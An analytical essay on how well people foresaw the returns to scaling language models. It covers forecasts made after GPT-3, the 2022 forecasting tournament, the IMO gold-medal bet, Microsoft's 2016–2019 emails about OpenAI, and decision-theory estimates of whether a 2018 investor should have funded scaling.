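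Selection also affects which sceptics are remembered. Marcus is easy to quote because he wrote clearly and kept writing. Researchers who thought scaling would bring moderate gains, and said so in a sentence at the end of a paper, are mostly left out of later accounts. The 2016 survey suggests that many people held views in the middle.

### Reactions to GPT-3

In May 2020 a blogger writing as nost responded to the GPT-3 paper with a post titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". A commenter asked what nost would have predicted beforehand for a model with 175 billion parameters. The commenter wrote that without a clear answer, the review was nothing but hindsight bias.

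Nost argued that a simple extension of existing results would have predicted GPT-3's performance. Language models had already grown from 1.5 billion parameters to 8.3, 11 and 17 billion, with better results each time, and OpenAI had reported in 2019 that GPT-2's scores without fine-tuning rose with model size. Nost therefore saw GPT-3 as confirming a familiar but untested prediction. Those results all predate GPT-3, so the general direction was foreseeable by early 2020. But nost gave the forecast after reading the paper, and the forecast contained no scores. A commenter replied with a list of tests on which GPT-3's scores had stayed flat across several model sizes and then risen. Nost looked at the same graphs and saw only noise. Since two informed people disagreed about what the curves showed even with the results in front of them, it is hard to believe that the curves were obvious beforehand.

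Nost made one clear forecast in the discussion. He expected that people who wanted to get something done would always prefer fine-tuning to writing examples in a prompt, since a few days spent preparing training data gave better results. Two and a half years later, ChatGPT attracted an enormous number of users who only wrote prompts. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to make this possible, so users no longer had to do it themselves.

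In the draft *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost (2021) accepted most of the case for scaling. nost agreed that loss would keep falling as developers added data and computation, that it might reach the floor set by the randomness of text, and that a model that predicted text perfectly would have a large share of human abilities. But nost disagreed with enthusiasts about how quickly added computation would increase intelligence. The scaling laws would matter a great deal if a noticeable gain in intelligence took ten times the computation, but not at all if it took 10^100 times. Enthusiasts thought the gains came quickly because they saw GPT-3 as much more capable than GPT-2, which nost doubted.

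The main reason for doubt was that GPT-3, with examples in its prompt, did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned version of BERT some 500 times smaller. Either the tests failed to measure most of what GPT-3 could do, or the additional size had achieved very little. Nost suspected the tests. A larger model does better on a prompted test partly because it is better at the task and partly because it is better at identifying the intended task from the prompt, and the score doesn't separate the two.

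This led to predictions that the next generation of models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine language work, but they would not be intelligent in any way that GPT-2 was not, and they would remain weak at abstract reasoning. The first prediction looks right, but the last looks wrong, given that AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. By November 2021, nost no longer endorsed all of the draft and had marked one claim as mistaken.

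Branwen was also too pessimistic, as he had thought that the curves were starting to bend. He had read the scaling-law papers, but according to *The Scaling Hypothesis* the results of the largest models of 2019 and early 2020, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had given him doubts. He also wrote in 2020 that GPT-3 was unlikely to persuade many organisations to change their research, let alone start an arms race. That October, he reported that nobody had announced a comparable model larger than Turing-NLG. He took this as a sign that rivals did not believe in scaling, although they had had only five months since GPT-3's release to plan, fund and train such a model. By 2022, he wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that Google and DeepMind were prioritising scale.

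His charge that researchers later claimed to have "predicted it all along" is plausible but too sweeping. Some people had grounds in early 2020 for expecting better scores from a larger model, and nost said so within days of the paper. But nobody has produced a forecast from before GPT-3 of what it would be able to do.

Branwen compares scaling with diffusion models, a new way of generating images that appeared in June 2020 and soon dominated the field. He has seen nobody even try to explain why people should have expected this. Scaling may have been more foreseeable. It may also be that "they made it bigger" is an easier story to tell afterwards than any explanation of why diffusion models succeeded.

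### Forecasts made with the scaling laws in hand

Anyone could read the scaling laws from January 2020 and see from May 2020 that they had held for GPT-3. If knowing the laws were enough to predict models' abilities, forecasts made after May 2020 should have been accurate.

In the summer of 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best score any language model would reach on two tests in each of the next four years. The tests were MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, reports that the forecasters had a cash incentive and access to experts and extensive evidence. One year later the results were well above the forecast for 2024. In early 2023 GPT-4 beat the forecast for 2025 on the one test for which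 OpenAI had published a score.

The forecasters were therefore about two years behind after one year. This is partly because scores don't depend on scale alone. Bowman notes that users discovered only months after GPT-3's release that it did better on hard problems when asked to write out its reasoning. A discovery like that raises mathematics scores without changing the loss, and nobody could have predicted it from a scaling law. He compares buying a larger model to buying a "mystery box" of useful abilities. Bowman worked at Anthropic as well as New York University, and he says that his points mainly reflect opinion in private laboratories, so he probably takes a favourable view of scaling.

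Researchers outside those laboratories were more divided. In spring 2022, two years after GPT-3, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 people who worked on language technology. Bowman reports that 51% agreed that solving some important practical problems would require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts, such as rules of grammar or symbolic logic. Because the statement refers only to "some" important problems, a person could agree with it and still expect scaling to bring large gains on everything else. The figure is therefore evidence that many respondents doubted scaling could solve every important problem, but not that they expected small gains from it.

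The largest record of forecasts comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 89 experts. According to the institute, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened by mid-2025.

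| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four outcomes are not independent, because the same improvements in language models lie behind all of them. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures a chance of 1 in 500. At the other extreme, if the other three always happened whenever the least likely one did, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The chance implied by each group's figures is somewhere in between. Most of the four misses come from one misjudgement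 about the pace of AI, so they are weaker evidence than four separate mistakes would be.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So the forecasters did not underestimate new technology in general, and an investor who assumed in 2018 that experts always do would have been right about language models but badly wrong about carbon capture.

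On the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than two trivial methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute warns that the trivial methods did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that extending a line would have given the right scores on MATH or MMLU.

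### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, was also the subject of a public disagreement between two writers on AI risk. Paul Christiano expects AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks sudden jumps are more likely. In November 2021 they looked for an event on which their forecasts differed, and found that they gave different odds of an AI winning a gold medal by 2025.

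Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) below 4%. He doubled his estimate after reviewing past problems and medal thresholds and realising that four correct answers out of six are enough for gold in some years. In early 2022, he recorded the final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, with his own estimate at 8% and Yudkowsky's at 16% or more. Because the problems might happen to suit an AI, Christiano also separately forecast a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of the year.

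They agreed to score the result in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log2(16/8), or 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log2(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit. The gains are unequal because both men thought gold was unlikely, so failure would have been little evidence for one forecast over the other.

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. It was somewhat unclear whether the forecast covered everything up to the end of 2025 or only systems that existed before that year's Olympiad. Christiano discussed this on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market eventually resolved to yes, and a comment on the original post reports that Christiano confirmed it.

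Yudkowsky beat Christiano by one bit, but at 16% he still expected that AI would not win gold. Several months after the two published their figures, the tournament's superforecasters gave gold a 2.3% chance, so Yudkowsky beat them by 2.8 bits under the same scoring rule. The experts gave 8.6%, close to Christiano's figure. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* believed that most people who worked in deep learning would have gone above 16%. Another gave 30% but, when asked why, offered only an intuition that the problem would prove easier than people thought.

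This is limited evidence about scaling, as Christiano said in advance. He planned to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40% if an AI won gold, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he wrote that the bet was a poor test of whether trends can be extrapolated, because few people had worked on automated theorem proving and there was hardly any trend to extend. Training methods had also changed by 2025. Amodei explained to Patel that developers now follow pretraining with a second phase in which models practise on tasks such as mathematics contests and are rewarded for success. A gold medal therefore reflects new training methods as well as larger models.

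### Why forecasters kept guessing too low

This run of low forecasts may mean that the returns to scaling, measured in abilities, were hard to foresee, and that good forecasters did about as well as anyone could. Or it may mean that the evidence was there and forecasters gave it too little weight.

If abilities were merely hard to foresee, some forecasts should have been too high and others too low. On AI benchmarks, the errors were all in the same direction. This is evidence of neglect, but weaker than the number of misses would imply, because Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both included MATH and MMLU.

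That overlap also provides the best evidence for neglect. The results of Steinhardt's first year were available by the summer of 2022, while the tournament was still running, and they showed that forecasts on the same two tests had been far too low. The tournament's participants had until the end of October to learn this, but their forecasts were also too low. The experts, who presumably knew the field better, gave the eventual outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which suggests that relevant knowledge was available and that many people did not use it.

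The evidence that the returns to scaling were hard to predict comes mostly from earlier, and from people who were paying close attention. Branwen had studied the scaling laws and still expected GPT-3 to disappoint. Amodei, who had helped to build GPT-2, remembers being 50% confident. If these two could not be confident in 2019 or early 2020, a sensible outsider with less information had good reason to be unsure.

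The right reading therefore depends on the date and the kind of return. By 2022 forecasters had the scaling laws, GPT-3 and a recent warning, so their low estimates look like a failure to use that evidence. The first reading fits the end of 2018 better. Baidu's curves made steady improvement in loss predictable, but the records from that time contain no forecast of GPT-3's abilities that an investor could have found, checked and acted on. The mistakes of 2022 are not evidence that people were careless in 2018, because most of what forecasters overlooked in 2022 did not exist in 2018.

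## How Microsoft judged OpenAI from 2016 to 2019

Between 2016 and 2019, Microsoft's executives repeatedly had to decide whether to pay for OpenAI's computing, and they gave their reasons in emails written before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out. These emails are probably the fullest public record of how a large investor judged AI research in those years.

The emails became public through two lawsuits. One from June 2019 was released in the Justice Department's antitrust case against Google (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). Most of the others come from Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018, and accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. A jury rejected his claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The Seattle news site GeekWire, which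 reviewed more than 200 of the documents, describes Musk's exhibits as a partial record selected to support his case. He had good reason to pick messages in which Microsoft's executives cared about profit and publicity, so the shortage of scientific discussion in the exhibits may partly reflect his choice.

### The 2016 computing deal

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supported OpenAI from its founding in December 2015 and, by Microsoft's account, supplied it with $50 million of computing for $10 million. Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a customer for its own cloud, Azure. In an internal presentation in August 2016, Microsoft staff listed the benefits as prestige in AI, publicity for Azure's new graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training), and a new audience of developers. The quality of OpenAI's research mattered to Microsoft mainly because it would make Azure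 look good.

The term sheet of September 2016, which appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, said OpenAI would pay Microsoft $10 million for computing with a list price of $60 million. Microsoft's executives later described the deal the same way. Sam Altman, who led OpenAI with Musk, had told Musk in late August that he had negotiated a $50 million donation of computing over three years. His figure was the difference between the list price and what OpenAI would pay.

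The discount cost Microsoft much less than that. Brett Tanzer, an Azure executive, wrote in 2017 that the company had projected a loss of $15 million over three years, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. If the loss is Microsoft's cost minus the $10 million OpenAI paid, supplying the computing would have cost about $25 million, or 42% of the list price. But OpenAI was on course to use up its three-year allowance in half that time.

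### The request for $300 million

On 11 August 2017, an OpenAI program beat a leading professional in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, sent congratulations. Altman soon replied with a proposal for a joint project on the full five-against-five game. The project would need about $300 million of computing at list prices, and OpenAI could pay for only a small part. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) quotes Altman's prediction that the project would lead to "major new breakthroughs".

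Jason Zander, who ran Azure, treated the request as a cloud deal. He told Nadella that it would make sense only if it directly brought in at least $500 million in extra revenue that Microsoft could not get more efficiently, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. His team then estimated a loss of about $150 million, and he called the deal a "non-starter". The two figures are consistent if Azure made 30 cents of gross profit on each extra dollar of sales, since $500 million in extra sales would then offset the $150 million loss.

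Zander was willing to write off a reasonable loss on OpenAI as marketing, and he thought publicity from Altman and Musk would help Azure. But his revenue condition left out the value of the research itself. That omission is easy to defend for this project, since a program that wins at Dota 2 has no obvious buyer. Altman had not asked for money to train a language model, and GPT-1 was still ten months away, so Zander was not refusing to scale language models.

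Microsoft's response to Altman's next offer is harder to defend. He proposed a partnership with Xbox, Microsoft's games business, in which OpenAI would share its technology and intellectual property in return for more support for its Dota research. The Xbox team liked the idea but would not pay for the $35 million to $50 million of computing that OpenAI wanted. Google supplied the computing for Dota instead.

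Microsoft might therefore have had access to OpenAI's technology before GPT-1 existed, for at most a sixth of the original price. It is uncertain whether the offer would have covered later work on language, because Altman pitched it as a way to bring reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, into Microsoft's games.

### The emails of January 2018

By January 2018, Tanzer was struggling to find anyone at Microsoft who would sponsor a larger deal, and Nadella asked his senior colleagues what to do. He wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it might help Microsoft. He also acknowledged that OpenAI was pushing AI at a level that none of Microsoft's own teams or partners matched. Musk, he added, was telling everyone that OpenAI was close to big breakthroughs in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a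 human mind. His colleagues were unconvinced:

- Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical" of an imminent breakthrough in AGI. He complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs".
- Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and had seen no immediate breakthrough. He described its work as games on the one hand and robots that learn from observation on the other, and he thought the discounts made no financial sense.
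- Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist, preferred AI that extends human abilities to AI that beats people. He suspected that OpenAI had chosen Dota to show how AI could crush humans, in line with Musk's warnings about the technology.

The executives were right that AGI was not imminent, but it was easy to reach that conclusion without considering whether larger text-predicting networks would be useful. Musk's enthusiasm may have made this omission more likely by raising expectations so high.

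Shum's description left out language, but it fairly reflected OpenAI's priorities. In June 2017, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, had sent Musk a progress report with sections on computation, Dota 2, learning new games, robotics and self-play, in which programs improve by competing against each other. Language came up only as something that competing programs might invent among themselves.

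The executives worried more about Amazon than about missing a discovery. Scott feared that OpenAI would leave for AWS and disparage Azure as it left. Zander's worst case was that OpenAI would then produce a major innovation and share it with Microsoft's competitor. He wrote that Microsoft should walk away only if it was convinced that OpenAI would produce no unique and valuable intellectual property that could give a rival cloud an advantage. Zander reasoned well about a gamble, because he recognised that an unlikely discovery could still matter a great deal. But his argument did not persuade Microsoft to expand the deal.

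### How much money OpenAI thought it needed

OpenAI's leaders believed in computation more strongly than Microsoft's did, though Sutskever had only recently come to this view. In February 2016 he emailed Musk that AI lacked key ideas and that large clusters of processors helped but "play a less important role". By June 2017 he attributed 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. He explained that researchers could now use hundreds of processors together to run an experiment a hundred times larger than a single machine could handle in a similar time. OpenAI (2024) published both emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a post contesting Musk's lawsuit.

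The released emails contain several estimates of what OpenAI's plans would cost.

| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Sutskever | $12 million at most for hardware and $5–6 million for running costs over the next year, to go from 600 to 5,000 GPUs |
| July 2017 | Sutskever | Less than $10 billion of hardware in total to build AGI |
| August 2017 | Altman | About $300 million of computing, at list prices, for the full game of Dota 2 |
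| December 2018 | Musk, after leaving | "billions per year immediately or forget it" |

OpenAI had far less money. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) reports that the nonprofit raised a total of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. It also writes that its leaders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. This recollection dates from 2024, and it helped OpenAI's legal case by explaining why a nonprofit could not raise enough. Sutskever's 2017 email supports a more modest claim, that hardware spending would grow exponentially but total less than $10 billion.

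None of these estimates was for a large language model. Altman's request for Dota was about 60 times the estimated cost of GPT-3's final training run, although his figure used list prices and GPT-3 would have cost more to train on the older chips of 2017. In 2017, OpenAI lacked a plan to build such a model more than it lacked the money.

Sutskever's forecasts would also have misled an investor who took them literally. In July 2017 he wrote that, within three years, robotics should be completely solved, AIs should consistently win programming competitions, and there should be convincing chatbots. Chatbots did improve a great deal, but robotics was far from solved by mid-2020. He expected researchers to find the algorithm for AGI by letting programs compete in simulated worlds. He was right about the importance of computation, but an investor guided by his email would have looked to games and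 robots.

### The investment of July 2019

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the control of its nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, according to Fortune's *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (2019). Microsoft could now buy a share of OpenAI's profits, which it could not have done in January 2018.

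The email from the Google case preserves some of Microsoft's reasons for investing in OpenAI. In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Nadella and Scott (2019) discussed the investment on 12 June, and Scott's message also went to Bill Gates. Scott wrote that he had been highly dismissive of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they competed to produce the most impressive game-playing "stunt". "That was a mistake," he added. He had begun to take them seriously when they used the infrastructure they had built to create language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy.

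Google worried Scott most. Microsoft had needed about six months just to train its own version of Google's BERT-large, and Google was already using such models in its products. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had recently risen by 10 percentage points, and Gmail's autocomplete was getting "scarily good". He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning.

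Scott withdrew his judgement that the game-playing projects were mere stunts. In the public passages, he neither withdrew his doubts about imminent AGI nor forecast what a model a hundred times larger than BERT would do. Redactions cover much of the email, including all of its last two pages, and may hide his views on OpenAI's research. The exhibit number begins with "DX", which usually marks a defendant's exhibit, so Google's lawyers probably introduced the email. A rival's praise for Google's technology would have helped them, which may explain why so much of the public text is about Google.

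Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, the same day and told her that it explained why he wanted to make the investment, so he seems to have already favoured the deal.

Gates objected and, according to Nadella's later testimony, wanted Microsoft to "just do our own" AI research. He was objecting to relying on OpenAI, which doesn't show that he expected little from larger models. Scott's email contained a reason to disagree with Gates, since a company several years behind would have had trouble catching up by itself. Nadella also testified that he and Scott found OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than the alternatives. Scott's email supports the part about language models, but Nadella was speaking years after ChatGPT's release, when it was easy to remember having been confident about them.

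In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to invest another billion. It also obtained a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to provide its cloud computing. Microsoft could also block major decisions because it supplied 85% of the partners' money.

Hood pointed out that the cap on profits was larger than 90% of public companies. The cap was 100 times $1 billion, or $100 billion, so she was right that it hardly limited anyone. She expected that, if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make more from Azure sales than from its share of the profits. Zander had also based his refusal in 2017 on Azure sales.

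### What the stake was later worth

Microsoft eventually invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. In May 2026 its stake was worth $228 billion, 17 times what it had invested, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft boss to testify on his role in OpenAI's founding* (2026). NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit*, from the same week, puts the stake at $135 billion. The lower figure is Microsoft's 27% share of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation from October 2025, and the higher one is close to 27% of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March 2026.

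NDTV also reports that the investment had grown to $92 billion within four years. However, Techzine's *Microsoft expected a $92B return on its OpenAI deal*, citing Bloomberg, identifies that number as a return Microsoft projected in 2023 planning documents.

The 17-fold gain is weak evidence about Microsoft's 2019 decision. About $10 billion of the $13 billion followed in January 2023, after ChatGPT, so Microsoft committed only a small part of the money on the evidence of 2019. It also made later rounds depend on OpenAI's results. Altman told employees in 2022 that they had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment. Microsoft's receipts have been much smaller than its paper gains. Republic World's *'Amateur City'* reports testimony that Microsoft had taken in nearly $9.5 billion of revenue linked to OpenAI by March 2025, which was less than it had invested.

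### What changed in seventeen months

Microsoft's executives had much better evidence about language models in June 2019 than in January 2018. GPT-1, BERT and GPT-2 all came out between those dates, so nobody at Microsoft could have overlooked them in January 2018. The improvement in Google Search was especially valuable evidence for an investor because it showed that a language model could improve a product that already made money, whereas Baidu's curves had shown only that error would keep falling.

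Some of the evidence predated the emails of January 2018. Baidu had published those curves a month earlier, and the Dota victory had already shown that OpenAI could train a system on a very large number of processors. Scott knew about the game-playing results but took them for stunts. He did not realise that the laboratories had also been practising large-scale training until they turned to language, so new evidence prompted him to reconsider the old. A more curious executive might have asked in 2017 what else OpenAI could do with its infrastructure. Sutskever had given Musk a good answer that June by explaining how much larger a single experiment could now be.

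The terms had changed too. In January 2018, Scott and Nadella had complained that Microsoft was renting out cheap hardware and learning nothing in return. The 2019 deal gave Microsoft a licence, exclusivity, a veto and a share of the profits, which let it keep more of the value of OpenAI's work. An executive could sensibly have turned down the old deal and accepted the new one without changing their opinion of the research.

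Competition makes Microsoft's decisions harder to interpret, because a company may pay to keep a partner away from a rival even if it expects only modest results from the research. Microsoft refused OpenAI a larger discount in 2018 despite its fear of Amazon, but its fear of Google clearly helped OpenAI's case in 2019. The $1 billion is therefore a poor measure of what Microsoft expected from scaling, and the earlier refusals are poor evidence that it expected nothing.

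Later accounts tend to make the change of mind look simpler. Windows Central attributes Scott's new interest to OpenAI's move to language models "like ChatGPT", which came out more than three years after his email. At the end of 2018, OpenAI had not released even GPT-2 and had no shares in its profits to sell, and the jump in Google's search results had probably not happened.

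## Whether a rational investor in 2018 should have spent more

Since Microsoft's decisions reveal little about what scaling was worth, it is more useful to estimate the value of the bet directly from the evidence available in 2018. By the simplest rule, an investor should go ahead if

probability that scaling pays × appropriable value > cost

Appropriable value is the part of an innovation's value that the investor who paid for it can keep. The rule doesn't use the actual outcome, so applying it avoids outcome bias. It assumes that the investor can survive a loss and must decide now or never, but in 2018 any investor could wait.

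### Probability, value and cost

A single training run of GPT-3 cost about $5 million, which paid for a research result. A company that wanted to sell the technology also had to pay for staff, failed runs, computers to serve customers, and larger successors. *The Scaling Hypothesis* put the budget for models with trillions of parameters at $10 million to $100 million each. Anyone who planned a business around scaling in 2018 would have needed something closer to the $1 billion that Microsoft committed in 2019.

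The probability of a payoff is the product of three estimates. Baidu's curves justified perhaps a two-thirds chance that loss would fall as forecast. If there was then a one-third chance that the lower loss would bring useful abilities, and a one-quarter chance that customers would pay enough for them, the probability of a payoff was 5.6%. Only the first estimate is based on measurements. An optimist who put the other two at one half and one third would get 11%, and a pessimist who put them at one fifth and one tenth would get 1.3%.

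The value of better language models depended heavily on who was investing. Google's advertising brought in about $95 billion in 2017. If better models had permanently raised that by 2% at little extra cost, Google would have gained $1.9 billion a year, which is worth $19 billion at an interest rate of 10%. A start-up had no such revenue to increase and would have had to invent a product.

Nobody in 2018 could have listed the products that larger models would make possible. Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws turn model building into engineering, because a developer can calculate what a given result will cost and compare that with its usefulness. They also note that some abilities stay unknown until someone types the right input. In one experiment, they used language models to make recommendations, a task people rarely gave them, and found that larger models did it better. A valuation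 from 2018 would have left out uses like this, so it could have been too low as well as too high. Investors therefore had good reason to distrust any single valuation, but not knowing the products didn't justify refusing to fund a cheap test.

### A $1 billion bet and a $10 million pilot

Suppose an investor believes that spending $1 billion on scaling has a 5% chance of returning $20 billion. These figures are illustrative but close to the rough estimates above. The expected profit from investing immediately is 5% × $20 billion − $1 billion, or zero.

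The investor could also run a $10 million pilot, which would succeed 90% of the time if scaling pays and 20% of the time if it doesn't.

P(pilot succeeds) = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 23.5%

P(scaling pays | pilot succeeds) = 0.045 / 0.235 = 19.1%

After a successful pilot, the bet is worth 19.1% × $20 billion − $1 billion, or $2.83 billion. After a failed one, the chance that scaling pays drops to 0.65% and the investor walks away. The plan "pilot, then bet only on success" is therefore worth

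0.235 × $2.83 billion − $0.01 billion = $0.655 billion

The pilot is worth $655 million, even though it doesn't make scaling any more likely to work, because it usually stops the investor from spending $1 billion when scaling won't pay off. Economists call this the value of information, meaning how much a test is worth because its result can change a later decision.

The advantage of the pilot doesn't depend on the 5% figure. This table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities.

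| Starting probability | Bet at once | Pilot, then bet only on success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$800 million | −$10 million |
| 2% | −$600 million | $136 million |
| 5% | $0 | $655 million |
| 10% | $1 billion | $1.52 billion |
| 30% | $5 billion | $4.98 billion |

At a starting probability of 1%, even a successful pilot leaves the probability too low to justify the bet, so the investor loses the $10 million. The pilot is the best choice for starting probabilities between about 1.2% and 29%. That range includes both the pessimist and the optimist above, so both would choose the pilot even though they would disagree about betting immediately.

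A small language model might have been a less reliable test than assumed here, since GPT-3's smaller versions could hardly do addition. Even if the pilot succeeded only half the time when scaling pays, the plan would still be worth $275 million. With the other figures unchanged, the pilot pays for itself as long as that success rate is above 21%, which is barely higher than its success rate when scaling doesn't pay.

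Testing whether scaling worked would have cost little compared with the mistake it could prevent. At 2020 prices, $10 million would have covered two training runs of GPT-3's size, and smaller models would have cost far less. This is a better argument for spending more than Branwen's in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where he calls the necessary budgets trivial compared with those of big scientific projects or Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent. His comparison shows only that rich companies could afford to scale, not that scaling was worth the money.

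### Copying by rivals

If rivals copy a successful result and the investor keeps only $5 billion, the expected return after a successful pilot is 19.1% × $5 billion, or $0.96 billion, which is less than the $1 billion cost. Even a successful pilot would not justify the bet, so the pilot would be a waste of money too. The investor has to keep at least $5.4 billion for the plan to break even.

Investors in 2018 had good reason to expect competitors to copy successful work. OpenAI and Google published their designs, and anyone could collect text from the web. Branwen thought competitors could reproduce GPT-3 fairly easily if they wanted to, though he warned against underestimating the undocumented adjustments involved. He also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the one secret about the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it could be built. Scientists approach a problem differently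 when they know it has an answer, and a company that shows scaling works gives its rivals this knowledge for free.

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, concluded that American producers captured only a "minuscule fraction" of the social returns from technological advances between 1948 and 2001. NBER's summary of the paper, *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), puts the fraction at about 2.2%. Innovators kept about 7% of the gains in the first year, and that share then fell by 20% a year as patents expired and competitors caught up.

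The same rate of erosion would have greatly reduced Google's hypothetical gain from better advertising. An extra $1.9 billion a year is worth $19 billion if it lasts forever, but only $6.3 billion if it shrinks by 20% a year, which is barely enough to justify the pilot. But the 2.2% is an average over most of the economy, and companies with strong patents, such as drug makers, keep much more.

Investors have previously confused a technology's total value with its value to them. Nordhaus considered a case where computer and internet companies kept 90% of the gains from their innovations. The companies' value would have risen by $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. With his estimates for the whole economy, the rise would have been only $400 billion. He speculated that overestimating what companies could keep had fed part of the dot-com bubble. Someone who correctly foresaw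 in 2018 that language models would become enormously useful could have made the same mistake.

### The firm, the shareholder and society

When others copy a firm's research, they gain most of the value the firm loses. If scaling is worth $20 billion in total and the firm keeps $5 billion, the firm should not even run the pilot, although the same plan is still worth $655 million to society as a whole. The result is too little investment from society's point of view, even though no private investor has made a mistake.

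A shareholder who owns a little of every technology company is somewhere in between. They don't mind if one holding takes business from another, but they do lose any gains that reach customers as lower prices. They can also tolerate a 95% chance of losing the money more easily than a small company can, because their other holdings can make up the loss.

For a $1 billion bet made at once, the break-even probability depends on whose gains count:

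| Decision maker | Value counted if scaling pays | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that expects copying | $5 billion | 20% |
| Firm that can hold off its rivals | $20 billion | 5% |
| Shareholder in the firm and its rivals | $5–20 billion | 5–20% |
| Society, if its gain is four times a firm's $20 billion | $80 billion | 1.25% |
| Society, if a firm's $20 billion is 2.2% of the total | $909 billion | 0.11% |

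The factor of four comes from *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018), which studied American firms' spending on research and development (R&D). It found that the ratio of social to private returns on additional R&D had risen from three to four. The paper came out in May 2018, so a careful investor or official could have read it that year. An earlier study, *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, allowed for the possibility that a firm's research merely takes customers from its competitors. It found that the benefits of knowledge spreading between firms outweighed this effect, and that social returns were at least twice private returns.

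The last two rows of the table differ by a factor of 11 because the studies measure different things. Lucking and colleagues estimated the return on additional R&D from firms' performance, whereas Nordhaus estimated how the gains from all technological advances divided between producers and consumers. Neither studied language models. One would also have to subtract any harm the models did. Even so, society needed a much lower chance of success than a private firm did to justify the spending.

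### Reasons to wait

An investor who doesn't invest today can still invest next year. Economists call this a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the obligation to buy something at a set price. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under uncertainty*, based a theory of investment on this idea. Companies usually can't recover money they have invested, and waiting can bring better information. Investing now therefore has a hidden cost, the lost chance to decide later.

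*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) illustrates this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100, so building now earns $300 on average. If the company instead waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it has a 50% chance of earning $850, which is worth $386 today. Waiting is therefore worth $86 more than building now. The company should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642.

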